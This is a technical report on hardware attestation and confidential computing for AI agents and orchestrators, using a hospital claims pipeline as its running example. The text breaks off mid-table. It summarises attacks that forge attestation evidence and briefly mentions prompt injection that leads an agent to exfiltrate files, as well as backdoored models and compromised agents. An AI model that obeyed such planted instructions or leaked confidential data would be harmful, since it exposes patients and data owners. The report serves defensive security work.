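# Hardware attestation for communication between AI agents and their orchestrators

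## Agents, orchestrators and signed evidence from hardware

Hardware attestation establishes what software is running on a remote computer. The computer's processor measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that the processor's maker has certified. A verifier then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expected. Companies that rent servers use attestation to decide whether to send their data to a machine in another firm's data center. Engineers now want it for AI agents too, because agents send each other confidential material over the network, often between machines that belong to different firms.

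### What agents and orchestrators send each other

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps, calls tools and exchanges messages with other programs. An orchestrator is the component that starts agents, assigns them tasks and passes messages and results between them.

When an orchestrator delegates a task to an agent, it usually sends documents, earlier conversation and customer records for context along with the instructions. It often sends credentials too, such as the API keys the agent uses to log in to other services. The agent returns its results over the same connection. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that agents accumulate such material across sessions and work in pipelines that no single party fully controls. An attacker who reads one agent's memory may therefore obtain credentials for several other systems.

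Most of the examples that follow use two published protocols. One is Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. It governs how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the protocol's four objects. An agent card is a file at a fixed path on the agent's web domain that lists the agent's skills, its network addresses and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed or waiting for authorization. A message carries text, files or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller sees its card and the task's progress but not its tools, memory, model or plan.

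The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers calls from an agent to a tool, such as a database or search service. In July 2026 its maintainers changed it from a stateful two-way protocol into a stateless request-and-response protocol, which lets an operator spread successive calls over many machines behind one address (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Suppose a hospital group runs an orchestrator, O, on one cloud. O delegates insurance claim checks to an agent, A, which a specialist firm runs on a second cloud. O and A each run in a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the cloud's operator cannot read. A calls another agent, B, which turns drug names into billing codes, and a tool server, T, which returns patient records over MCP. The operators of B and T decide whether to run them on protected hardware too. An attacker, M, controls the network between all of these and has some machines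 of its own, which may be genuine and of the same model as A's.

### Why a certificate is not enough

Agents mostly rely on ordinary web security. The 2025 Agent2Agent (A2A) specification required HTTPS in production and had identity handled at the HTTP layer, outside the protocol's own messages. HTTPS runs over Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts web traffic. In TLS, a server presents a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular hostname. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key.

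When O connects to A's address, it thus learns that the other end holds the private key for that name, but nothing about the program that uses the key. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which standardizes internet protocols), notes that a compromised machine can still present a valid certificate and pass as trusted. TLS also doesn't show where the private key is stored. The handshake looks the same to the hospital if an intruder takes over A, an administrator copies the key to another machine, or the specialist firm quietly installs a version of A that logs every patient record.

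The cloud operator poses a related problem, because whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a host, can normally read everything in those machines. Forough and colleagues observe in their survey that prompt filters, sandboxes and other software defenses around agents give no protection against someone with that much privilege. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but by the survey's figures they are two to four orders of magnitude slower, too slow for interactive use of a large language model.

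### Protected processors, virtual machines and GPUs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or change, barring attacks on the hardware itself. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that an encryption engine in the processor encrypts data on the way to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. Intel's SGX, an early design for servers and PCs, protects part of one application, and developers generally have to rewrite the program to use it.

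A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. The two main server implementations are Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Under TDX, the processor encrypts each VM's memory with a separate key and hides its registers from the hypervisor when control passes back to it. The hypervisor still starts and stops the VM and can refuse to run it, so TDX protects secrecy and integrity but not availability. An agent can run in a confidential VM largely unchanged, along with its operating system and libraries. However, all of that software is then inside the protected area, and a flaw in any of it may expose the agent.

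A confidential GPU extends the protection to the graphics processor, where the model usually runs. A TEE in the main processor does not cover the GPU's own memory, which holds the model's weights and the working state of each conversation, including a running record of the text so far. NVIDIA's H100, the first widely used GPU with a confidential mode, protects this memory from the host and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the confidential VM.

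Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% had such technology in production and 57% were testing it. Those figures cover all uses, from payment systems to model training. They also found no established framework that combines the pieces into end-to-end protection for agents. A boundary around A's memory does not protect B, T or the paths between them.

### One attestation, step by step

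Isolation alone does O little good, because a confidential VM looks like any other server from outside. Attestation lets O tell them apart. The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334, January 2023). The attester, here A's machine, produces evidence about its own state. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and issues an attestation result. The relying party, here O, acts on that result. One machine can hold more than one of these roles. In the simplest arrangement, the hospital runs the verifier on the same machine as O.

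1. O generates a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and sends it to A.
2. Software inside A's confidential VM copies the nonce into the report data, a short field (64 bytes on both TDX and SEV-SNP) that it may fill with any value. It then requests a report from the hardware.
3. The platform adds the measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software that it loaded into the VM. It also adds facts about its own state, such as firmware versions and whether someone has enabled a debugging mode that would open the VM to inspection.
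4. The platform signs all of this with its attestation key. On SEV-SNP a separate security processor on the chip does the signing. On TDX the processor first issues a report that only the same machine can check, and a small SGX program on that machine turns it into a signed statement for outsiders.
5. A sends the signed evidence to O.
6. The verifier checks the signature, then the certificate chain: a certificate for the attestation key, a certificate for the key that signed it, and so on up to a root key belonging to Intel or AMD. The hospital has installed that root key in advance.
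7. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one O sent, and compares the measurement and the firmware versions with the policy. If they pass, O sends the task.

The scheme depends on a division inside the attester. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the target environment, whose state the evidence describes, from the attesting environment, which collects the facts and signs them. They require enough isolation between the two that the target cannot forge evidence about itself. In A's case the VM is the target. Whoever writes the VM's software can choose any report data but cannot set the measurement that appears beside it. The signature covers both, so a recipient can conclude that software with a given hash, running on a given kind of hardware, supplied the report data.

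The nonce proves only that the hardware signed the statement after O chose the number, which rules out a replay of an earlier statement. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a statement may be much older than its signature. For example, a VM may have been running for a month since it was measured at startup. A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but many TEEs have no clock that the machine's operator could not tamper with. The architecture also allows a central service to send identifiers to all parties at intervals, which avoids a fresh exchange for every check but gives a less precise indication of the time.

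Checking a measurement against policy requires known-good measurements, which RFC 9334 calls reference values. These typically come from whoever built the software. If the specialist firm publishes the image that A runs, the hospital can compute the expected hash itself. A match shows that A's VM started from that image. A person still has to examine the image to find out whether it handles patient records properly.

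The policy also has to state which machines are acceptable, because the maker's certificate shows only that the chip is genuine. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before admitting them to its network. It may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy one from the same manufacturer. M can rent a genuine machine, boot the same public image that A uses, and get valid evidence with the right measurement. A verifier that checks only the chip and the image cannot distinguish M's copy from A.

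When the verifier is a separate service, evidence can reach it in two ways. In the background-check model, A sends its evidence to O, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, A sends its evidence directly to the verifier, obtains a signed result and shows it to O, and later to anyone else who accepts that verifier. A passport saves time and still works when the verifier is offline, but the state it describes may be out of date. A background check is fresher, but the verifier must be reachable at that moment. As Mihalcea notes, it also reveals to the verifier which parties are talking and when, which may itself be a disclosure for a hospital that uses an outside verifier.

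### The TLS 1.3 handshake

Evidence reaches O over a network that M controls, so it matters how O and A set up their connection. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* is the current standard. The IETF issued it in 2026 as RFC 9846, a minor update of the 2018 text. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on secret keys and at least one proves its identity.

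Both ends use a mathematical group with a public starting element *g*, in which nobody has a practical way to recover *x* from *g^x*. O picks a secret random number *x* and sends its key share, *g^x*, in a first message, the ClientHello. A picks a secret number *y* and replies with its own key share, *g^y*, in the ServerHello. Each then raises the key share it received to the power of its own secret number. Since (*g^y*)^*x* = (*g^x*)^*y* = *g^xy*, both get the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper who has seen only *g^x* and *g^y* cannot compute. The new standard forbids endpoints from reusing a key share in another connection. It also allows newer key-exchange methods that take a different form but still give both ends a shared secret.

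At this point O shares a secret with somebody. It could be M, who might have intercepted the ClientHello and answered with a key share of its own. Three messages from A settle the matter, all of them already encrypted:

- The Certificate message holds A's certificate, with its hostname and public key.
- The CertificateVerify message holds a signature, made with the certificate's private key, over a hash of the whole handshake so far. The hash covers both key shares, so if M had swapped one of them, O's own hash would differ and the signature would fail.
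- The Finished message holds a keyed checksum over the same transcript plus the certificate and its signature. The key for the checksum comes from the shared secret, which shows that the sender of the certificate also holds that secret.

O then sends its own Finished message. By default, only the server authenticates itself. If A needs to verify O's identity, it must request a certificate from O during the handshake, and O answers with the same kinds of message.

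Both ends turn the shared secret into working keys by repeated hashing. At several points they mix in a hash of the transcript, Rescorla's term for the messages exchanged so far. How much of the transcript goes into each key matters a good deal when evidence is involved.

| Secret | What goes into it besides *g^xy* | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake traffic secrets | ClientHello and ServerHello | Encrypt the certificate, its signature and the Finished messages |
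| Application traffic secrets | Everything up to the server's Finished message | Encrypt the data that follows, such as tasks and results |
| Exporter secret | Everything up to the server's Finished message | Gives applications values particular to this connection |

The handshake traffic keys are derived before O has seen any certificate, so they don't depend on A's identity. The application traffic keys do, because the transcript includes A's certificate and signature by then. Each stage has two secrets, one for each direction. The exporter secret lets a program outside TLS obtain a value that both ends can compute and an eavesdropper cannot, without handling the encryption keys.

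TLS also lets returning clients reconnect with a shorter handshake. After a full handshake, A can send O a ticket, valid for up to seven days, that O can use to reconnect. On the resumed connection, A sends neither a certificate nor a new signature, because its identity carries over from the earlier connection. Anything O learned about A's software during the first connection is then as old as the ticket, or older if A has kept issuing new tickets.

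Nothing in the ordinary TLS handshake refers to the hardware. If O receives A's evidence over a TLS connection, it has two signatures, one by the certificate's key over the handshake and one by the attestation key over the measurement and the report data. Even if both are valid, they do not show that they came from the same machine. To try to link them, a designer can have the software in A's VM put a value connected with the handshake, called the binder, into the report data, either next to the nonce or hashed together with it. A connection that carries evidence in addition to the usual handshake is called attested TLS.

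## The assumed attacker and attacks on the hardware itself

How much O can rely on A's evidence depends on what M can do. So far, this report has assumed that M controls the network and owns a few machines. Designers of confidential computing have mostly focused on a different attacker, the company that runs the server, and their protections are strongest against it.

### Four classes of attacker

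Forough and colleagues sort the attackers an agent may face into four classes, which they rank by strength.

An external attacker controls no privileged software but can give A material to read, such as a web page with hidden instructions, and observe A's output. Attestation hardly helps here. The TEE keeps A's prompts and files from the host's administrators, but A may obey the hidden instructions and send the files out itself, and its attestation evidence does not change.

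A compromised co-tenant is another customer's workload on the same physical server, without control of the hypervisor. It can try to infer A's data from the timing of shared caches and the memory bus, or from what earlier programs left in GPU memory. Forough and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one tenant reconstruct another's entire conversation with a language model from such leftover data. A confidential VM blocks direct reads and isolates tenants better than an ordinary VM, but timing and similar signals still leak, and O cannot tell from the evidence whether another tenant is observing them.

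A malicious infrastructure operator controls the hypervisor, the cloud's management software and the configuration of the hardware. Confidential computing exists mainly to protect against this attacker. If O checks A's evidence properly, the operator can't read A's prompts, model weights or credentials inside the TEE, or alter the program as it runs. The operator can still switch A off or deny it computing time. It can also restore an old copy of A's stored data, unless A has a separate way to detect this, and it can read whatever A sends to an unprotected service.

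A compromised agent is a member of the pipeline that an intruder has taken over, or that was hostile from the start. If B is compromised, it can return false billing codes, replay old messages or plant misleading notes in memory it shares with A. Attestation lets A check which software B runs and authenticate the connection between them. It can't show that B answers honestly, and A's check of B doesn't cover the services B calls.

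M combines several of these. It is an outsider on the network, but it operates the machines it owns, so it controls their hypervisor and startup firmware and can open their cases. The hospital may have good reason to trust the cloud where A runs, but that doesn't help if M can get O to accept one of M's own machines in A's place.

In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) present Omega, a system they built to run many agents inside one confidential VM on AMD SEV-SNP, with an NVIDIA H100 for the model. They assume an adversary who controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the drivers, the network, the storage and the scheduler, and who can replay or forge messages. They also distrust models, tools and peer agents until Omega has measured and authenticated them. After that, they assume each component behaves as its measurement implies, and they don't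 defend against a later compromise. They exclude physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks altogether, whereas Forough and colleagues count side channels as partly covered and treat invasive physical attacks as a residual risk. On either account, there is no guarantee of stopping an operator who plugs a device into the memory slots.

### Four assumptions behind the guarantees

The guarantees in the survey by Forough and colleagues assume that the hardware and its attestation mechanism work as specified, the measured code is the code the relying party means to trust, the cryptography holds, and the verifier does its checks correctly. They call these assumptions conventional and add that the guarantees weaken if any fails. Each assumption has been challenged since 2025.

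The assumption about code is limited, because a matching measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct, as the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes. If someone poisoned A's model during training, or slipped a backdoor into the image before the specialist firm published its hash, A will still pass attestation. The hash may also cover less than the hospital thinks. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an IETF draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), lists an advisory that Edgeless Systems published in August 2026 about Contrast, its software for running containers in confidential VMs. The policies that Contrast generated failed to detect some substitutions of one program image for another. The advisory has a severity between 9 and 10 on the ten-point CVSS scale, the industry standard for rating security flaws.

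Some of the code also comes from the cloud operator. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) reports that AWS was the only one of the three largest clouds whose VM firmware outsiders could read and rebuild. On Microsoft's and Google's machines, customers had to trust the operator for part of the measurement.

SEV-SNP depends on AES to encrypt memory, SHA-384 to compute measurements and ECDSA P-384 to sign evidence. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so it is unclear whether attestation signatures are affected. Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to TDX, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*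 notes that Intel has given no date.

Verifiers also fail because of ordinary software flaws. Two advisories for Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI workloads, were published on August 16, 2026, both with a severity of 9.1. One describes a flaw that could let the software accept SEV-SNP evidence with empty or missing report data. Without the nonce and the binder that belong in that field, a valid signature shows only that some genuine machine ran the right software at some point, perhaps long ago and for someone else.

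### Attacks that need only software

The assumption that the hardware is sound has held up worst. Two attacks from 2026 need only the kind of software access that lets someone change a server's firmware settings, and the operator class already includes everyone with that access.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) is one of a series of attacks on the internal wiring of AMD's chips. It lets a malicious host start a server with its memory protections inactive, even though the startup checks pass. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the server's startup firmware. Skyfall, made public in the same week, requires only the hypervisor and reads the VM's data without faking its attestation evidence.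 Researchers have demonstrated both attacks in lab tests on AMD's EPYC server processors.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan generation of EPYC processors. The attack recovers the root seed of the VCEK, the key with which an AMD processor signs evidence. The processor derives the VCEK from this seed and its firmware version number, so anyone who has the seed can compute the key for a firmware version that the machine doesn't run and sign a statement that the machine is fully patched.

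Omega's threat model would not exclude either attack as physical, because an adversary who controls the host can carry out both. The attacks instead violate the separate assumption that the hardware functions correctly. Once the maker has fixed such a flaw, a verifier can refuse older firmware. The stolen seed undermines that response too, because a thief can also forge the firmware version in the evidence.

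### Attacks on the memory bus

Memory modules sit in slots on the motherboard, so everything the processor writes to them crosses wires that a person with the case open can reach. Confidential VMs depend on the processor encrypting that traffic. On servers the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Someone reading the wires can therefore recognize repeated values and use the pattern to work out secrets such as signing keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the move from PCs to servers. Intel's early SGX chips protected 512 MB of memory and could detect tampering and replay. The server versions protect up to 1 TB but lack those checks, so someone who can also interfere with the traffic can make the processor accept old or misplaced data.

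In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) broke SEV-SNP's attestation end to end using one-time access to a memory module, which they made misreport its size. Their findings became public in December 2024. AMD warns in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* that an administrator of a host with a non-compliant module could do the same from software, without physical access. AMD issued firmware that checks for the resulting memory aliasing at startup and sets a bit in the evidence when it finds none, so O's policy can require that bit.

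Battering RAM, from much of the same team, followed in September 2025. Its device behaves normally while the server starts, passes the new check, and then misbehaves. The device would leave no trace, and KU Leuven, where part of the team works, suggests that a government agency or a data center's maintenance staff might install one.

In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue only read traffic on the bus. They extracted an SGX attestation key in 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. They told The Hacker News (2025) that this "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

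Both 2025 attacks worked only on machines with DDR4 memory, the older standard. Chuang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on WireTap, extended the listening attack to DDR5 and so to current servers. They built their setup for less than $1,000 with secondhand instruments, tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, which is an obstacle for a visiting technician but not for M on its own server.

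The researchers extracted the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys, even though Intel's own service rated the machine fully up to date. They used it to sign arbitrary SGX and TDX evidence on computers that had no protection. They also presented evidence from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as though the GPU were in their own machine, and ran a language model's front end without protection while it passed every check. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential VM. AMD had added a feature to hide a VM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the encrypted data on the memory bus.

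*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that tampers with DDR5 memory rather than only listening to it. A device drops chosen memory writes, so the processor keeps reading old data that still decrypts correctly. The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim VM. On TDX, the researchers switched a confidential VM into debug mode and forged attestation reports. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

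| Attack | Platforms | Access and cost | What the researchers obtained | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | SEV-SNP, third- and fourth-generation EPYC | One-time access to a memory module, about $10 | False SEV-SNP attestation | AMD issued a firmware fix |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Brief access to the motherboard, under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; corruption of SEV-SNP memory | Intel: out of scope |
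| WireTap (October 2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Physical access, under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the kernel, under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX evidence; signing keys from an AMD confidential VM | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop (September 2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the host's software, under $200 | Control of TDX VMs and forged TDX evidence | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

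Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing its 2021 statement that this kind of memory encryption gives limited secrecy, and no protection against tampering or replay, when an attacker has physical access to the hardware. It did not plan to list the attacks in the CVE catalogue, the public register of security flaws, but it recommended an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged for DDR5, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that no microcode update can repair the memory encryption on existing Intel processors, and they expect the attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

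### What one stolen attestation key is worth

An attestation key belongs to a single processor, but its theft endangers every verifier that accepts the same type of platform, not only the agents on that machine.

Suppose A runs on TDX, and M buys a genuine TDX server and extracts its key. M intercepts O's connection and receives O's nonce. M then forges a report that contains A's measurement, which anyone can compute from the published image, lists current firmware versions, and shows debug mode as off. M puts the nonce and a binder for its own connection to O in the report data, and signs the report with the stolen key.

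The verifier finds a valid signature, a certificate chain that ends at Intel's root, and the correct nonce, measurement and versions. O then sends the patient records to an ordinary computer with no TEE. The next day, M can use the same key with B's or T's measurement. If an orchestrator's policy accepts any up-to-date TDX machine, every agent is therefore only as secure as the worst-guarded such machine in the world.

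Several things limit this attack. A key from an Intel machine cannot sign AMD evidence, so O could reject the forgery if it knew that A runs on SEV-SNP. If O also requires a web certificate for A's hostname, M needs the private key for that too. Intel or AMD can revoke a machine's certificate once they learn of the theft, but they would have no reason to know if the thief worked in private on its own server.

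M can also attack without forging evidence, by running its own genuine copy of A and reading that VM's memory over the bus. The evidence is then all true, but it doesn't show whether the machine is in a place where nobody hostile can open it, which O needs to know.

### Endorsing particular machines

Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that, until processors with stronger memory encryption arrive, the best defense is to keep attackers from physically reaching a machine, so that they can't attach anything to it. Sakurai therefore proposes that a verifier learn which organization manages the machine as well as what it runs.

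The design adds a second chain of certificates alongside the chip maker's. Each SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP or Arm CCA processor has a unique identifier, the chip ID, which appears in the evidence or in the maker's certificates. When an organization installs a server, its administrator extracts the chip ID and checks it against the maker's root certificate. The organization then uses its own certificate authority to sign a certificate over the chip ID, and publishes that certificate. Sakurai chose the chip ID over the attestation key because the key changes with every security update, and the organization would have to reissue its certificates each time.

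O's verifier first performs ordinary attestation. It then validates the organization's certificate chain and checks that the chip ID in the organization's certificate matches the one from the evidence. M can copy A's organizational certificate, which is public, but that certificate identifies A's processor. The maker's certificate for the stolen key identifies M's processor, so the check fails. On SEV-SNP, the chip ID is a field of the report that a forger could set to any value, so the defense works only if the verifier also checks that field against AMD's certificate for the signing key.

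If the organization sells or loses a machine, it adds the machine's certificate to a revocation list without waiting for Intel or AMD to act.

Sakurai measured a prototype on a Google Cloud TDX machine and an Azure SGX machine, running each operation at least 200 times. The additional check took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, adding 36% to the time for ordinary local verification. On SGX it took about 5.5 milliseconds but added only 4.5%, because the baseline there included a call to Microsoft's remote attestation service. Registering a machine took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds, and checking the revocation list added less than 1 millisecond. For Arm CCA, Sakurai had to use an emulator because no production hardware existed. These times are short compared with a network round trip, and even shorter compared with a call to a language model. The measurements cover only speed, and the paper does not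 formally analyze the design.

Others have tried to establish the same fact. AMD lets cloud providers sign evidence with a key tied to the provider, the VLEK, but other organizations apparently cannot get one. Intel's scheme for owner-signed endorsements works much like TEE Anchor but covers only SGX and TDX. Intel also mentioned in its reply to the bus attacks that owners can show which platforms they control. Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), link a confidential VM to a trusted platform module, a separate security component whose key the cloud operator certifies. Sakurai cites their timings of roughly 300 milliseconds for a statement from a virtual module and 550 for one from a physical chip, and objects that the module introduces its own weaknesses. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of chip IDs and locations. Its members witness machines in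 person and vote on additions, which suits participants who distrust one another but makes registration slow and expensive.

All of these schemes require some of the trust that confidential computing was meant to remove. The hospital used a confidential VM to avoid relying on the cloud operator, but now it relies on the operator's locks, guards and hiring. Sakurai acknowledges this and excludes anyone with physical access to the organization's own machines, whether through mismanagement or a compromised supply chain. The maintenance worker KU Leuven describes is one such person. A few months before TEE.fail, Sardar made the related point that in a public cloud, the provider is the only source of truth about where a machine is.

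An endorsement also doesn't address Mior, because an operator who tampers with the BIOS of its own server will still have a valid organizational certificate for it. The scheme has little overhead and protects O from strangers with genuine hardware, but it adds no protection against a malicious operator.

O also needs a way to get the right chip IDs, a problem that participants in the IETF's discussions have raised. Sakurai leaves the distribution of certificates out of scope. Getting the IDs may be easy where one cloud endorses all its machines, but an orchestrator that meets agents from firms it has never dealt with needs some other way to decide whose endorsement counts.

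### An attacker who holds the agent's TLS key

Matching chip IDs also does not help when M presents evidence that comes from A's own processor. In a common design for attested TLS, software in A's VM generates a key pair, places the public key in the report data and signs the handshake with the private key. O infers that whoever signed the handshake is inside the TEE. This private key is separate from the platform's attestation key, which the agent's software never handles.

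Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analyze an attacker who has obtained the TLS private key. With this key, M can sign the handshake with O and relay genuine evidence from A. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, Cocos AI was vulnerable because it tied the evidence to the key but not to the TLS channel. Sardar's earlier work had assumed a stronger attacker, who might hold the server's certified long-term key or the attestation key. The precedent was Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that extracted SGX keys without physical access.

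The dispute is over how M might get the TLS key. Sardar and colleagues name two routes in their slides. Somebody other than the agent may have the key from the start, because an administrator or a key server supplies it when the VM starts up. Or a flaw in the agent's code may leak it. For example, Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that became public in 2014, let outsiders read private keys from the memory of ordinary web servers.

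The IETF draft adds a third route, in which M guesses the key. A TLS key is only as unpredictable as the random numbers used to generate it, which usually come from the guest's own software. If an operator clones a VM or restores it from a snapshot, two copies may resume from the same internal state and generate the same key. Faulty software or firmware can have a similar effect. The draft cites CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in which some forms of RDSEED, the instruction programs use to get hardware randomness, could return insufficiently random values on affected AMD Zen 5 processors while signaling success. OpenSSL has a build option that can take its seed from RDSEED. Attestation would not expose the problem, because the evidence contains nothing about how the VM chose its key.

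According to the draft, the flaw does not establish a compromise of AMD's security processor or of any particular attested TLS product, and the researchers retrieved no real data from any real system. A known hardware fault could therefore plausibly lead to a guessable key, but there is no public case of anyone exploiting it this way.

Critics think it is unrealistic to assume that an attacker can get the key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an automated summary, states that this takes physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Sakurai's argument is more careful. Bugs in the agent's own software are outside what a TEE promises to prevent. Flaws in the platform either show up in attestation, as an outdated firmware version, or are unknown, in which case the whole TEE is compromised and the details of a TLS protocol no longer matter. The key could then leak only through a physical attack,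 which TEE Anchor rules out by showing that the machine is in safe hands. By this reasoning, TEE Anchor would also stop relays.

The argument depends on ignoring software bugs, which is hard to accept for agents because they share the VM with a whole operating system. The hospital loses its data whichever layer was at fault. The rest of the discussion still applies after some leaks. If M has only guessed a key, A's memory is still sealed, its firmware is current and its evidence is true, so a protocol that tied the evidence to the connection could still keep M out.

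Sardar and colleagues also use severity scores to conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The relay flaw scored 7.5 and BadRAM scored 5.3, while WireTap and TEE.fail have no score. This comparison is weak evidence. The two bus attacks have no score because the makers exclude physical access from what they promise, and TEE.fail let its discoverers forge evidence.

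How hard the premise is to meet depends mostly on how the operator handles the key. If A's software generates a new key inside the VM for each connection, from a sound source of randomness, M has to break into the VM or gain access to the memory bus, and has little time to use the key. If an administrator loads the same key into every copy of A, the administrator already holds it, and so does anyone who has broken into the administrator's key store.

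## What an agent's evidence covers

Even if the hardware is sound and O holds fresh evidence from A's own processor, that evidence is little more than a hash. The hash identifies A only if it was computed over everything that shapes A's behavior.

### The parts of an agent

An agent's own code may be a short loop that sends text to a language model and carries out the calls that come back. What A does therefore depends largely on the model's weights and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that tune a general model to one job. It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Forough and colleagues point out that an agent's effective permissions are written in ordinary language in this prompt and in the conversation, whereas a web service enforces permissions at typed interfaces with scoped credentials. Changing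 one sentence of A's system prompt may make A send billing data to a different address, without any change to its code. A's behavior also depends on the tools it may call, the policy that restricts those calls and the state of the GPU.

Different parties supply these parts. For example, the specialist firm might write A's code and prompt and train an adapter on billing records, but take the base model from another company. The hospital limits what A may do with patient data. Bodea and colleagues, whose Omega system runs many agents in one confidential VM, argue that an agent's identity should therefore reflect the code, the model and the other dependencies behind each result.

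A plain confidential VM gives O much less, only a single measurement taken at launch. If the firm packs everything into the image, weights included, any change alters the measurement, and O can't tell a corrected typo in the prompt from a replacement model. If the firm keeps the image small and A downloads its weights after startup, the measurement doesn't cover them unless code in the image checks them. If A calls a model over another company's API, the evidence covers the code that makes the call but not the model that answers. SEV-SNP's optional identity block lets a VM's owner commit in advance to an expected measurement, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*, but O still gets only one value for the whole image.

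### How Omega measures an agent in layers

Omega splits the measurement by how often each part changes. It measures the platform once, the model and the agent's code when a task first needs them, and the input and result every time. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation. Suppose the specialist firm runs A on Omega, and O is the user who sends it tasks.

At startup, the hardware measures only a small program called the trusted monitor, which runs at the VM's highest internal privilege level. The monitor contains a virtual trusted platform module (vTPM), a software version of the security chip found in many computers. The vTPM keeps running hashes in registers, hashing each new component together with the register's old value, so the final value depends on every component and their loading order. The monitor loads the VM's firmware, which loads the kernel with Omega's own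 platform code. Omega records the hash of each in the vTPM, compares it with an expected value stored in the monitor, and stops the boot if they differ. Because the expected values are part of the monitor, the hardware's measurement indirectly covers the firmware and kernel too. Agents run at a lower privilege level and can't access the monitor's memory, so a compromised agent can't rewrite the registers.

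The platform code next checks the GPU's evidence and opens an encrypted channel to the GPU. O then sends Omega a nonce. Omega generates a Diffie-Hellman key pair (a secret number and a public key share, as in the TLS handshake) and requests a report from AMD's security processor. Omega puts the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of the Diffie-Hellman public key into the report data. The field holds 64 bytes, so Omega presumably hashes the three together first. O receives the signed report, the full GPU report, the public key and the vTPM's values.

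In the report data, the nonce prevents M from replaying an old report, and the hash of the GPU's report prevents M from attaching a report from another GPU. The hash of the public key prevents M from substituting its own key and reading everything O sends afterward. If the checks pass, O generates its own key pair, completes the exchange and encrypts its requests with the shared key. O needs to do this only once.

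Each task then gets a smaller report. O sends the task with its own policy and a new nonce. For the first task, Omega fetches A's code, model, adapters and policy from a registry and stores a hash of each in protected memory. When A has finished, Omega hashes the input, O's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored hashes and the nonce in a differential report, which O receives along with the result. If the firm has updated the adapter since yesterday, O sees one changed hash and knows it is the adapter's.

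| Part | Who supplies it in the example | How Omega covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel, Omega's platform code | Whoever builds the Omega image | vTPM at startup, anchored in the hardware's measurement of the monitor |
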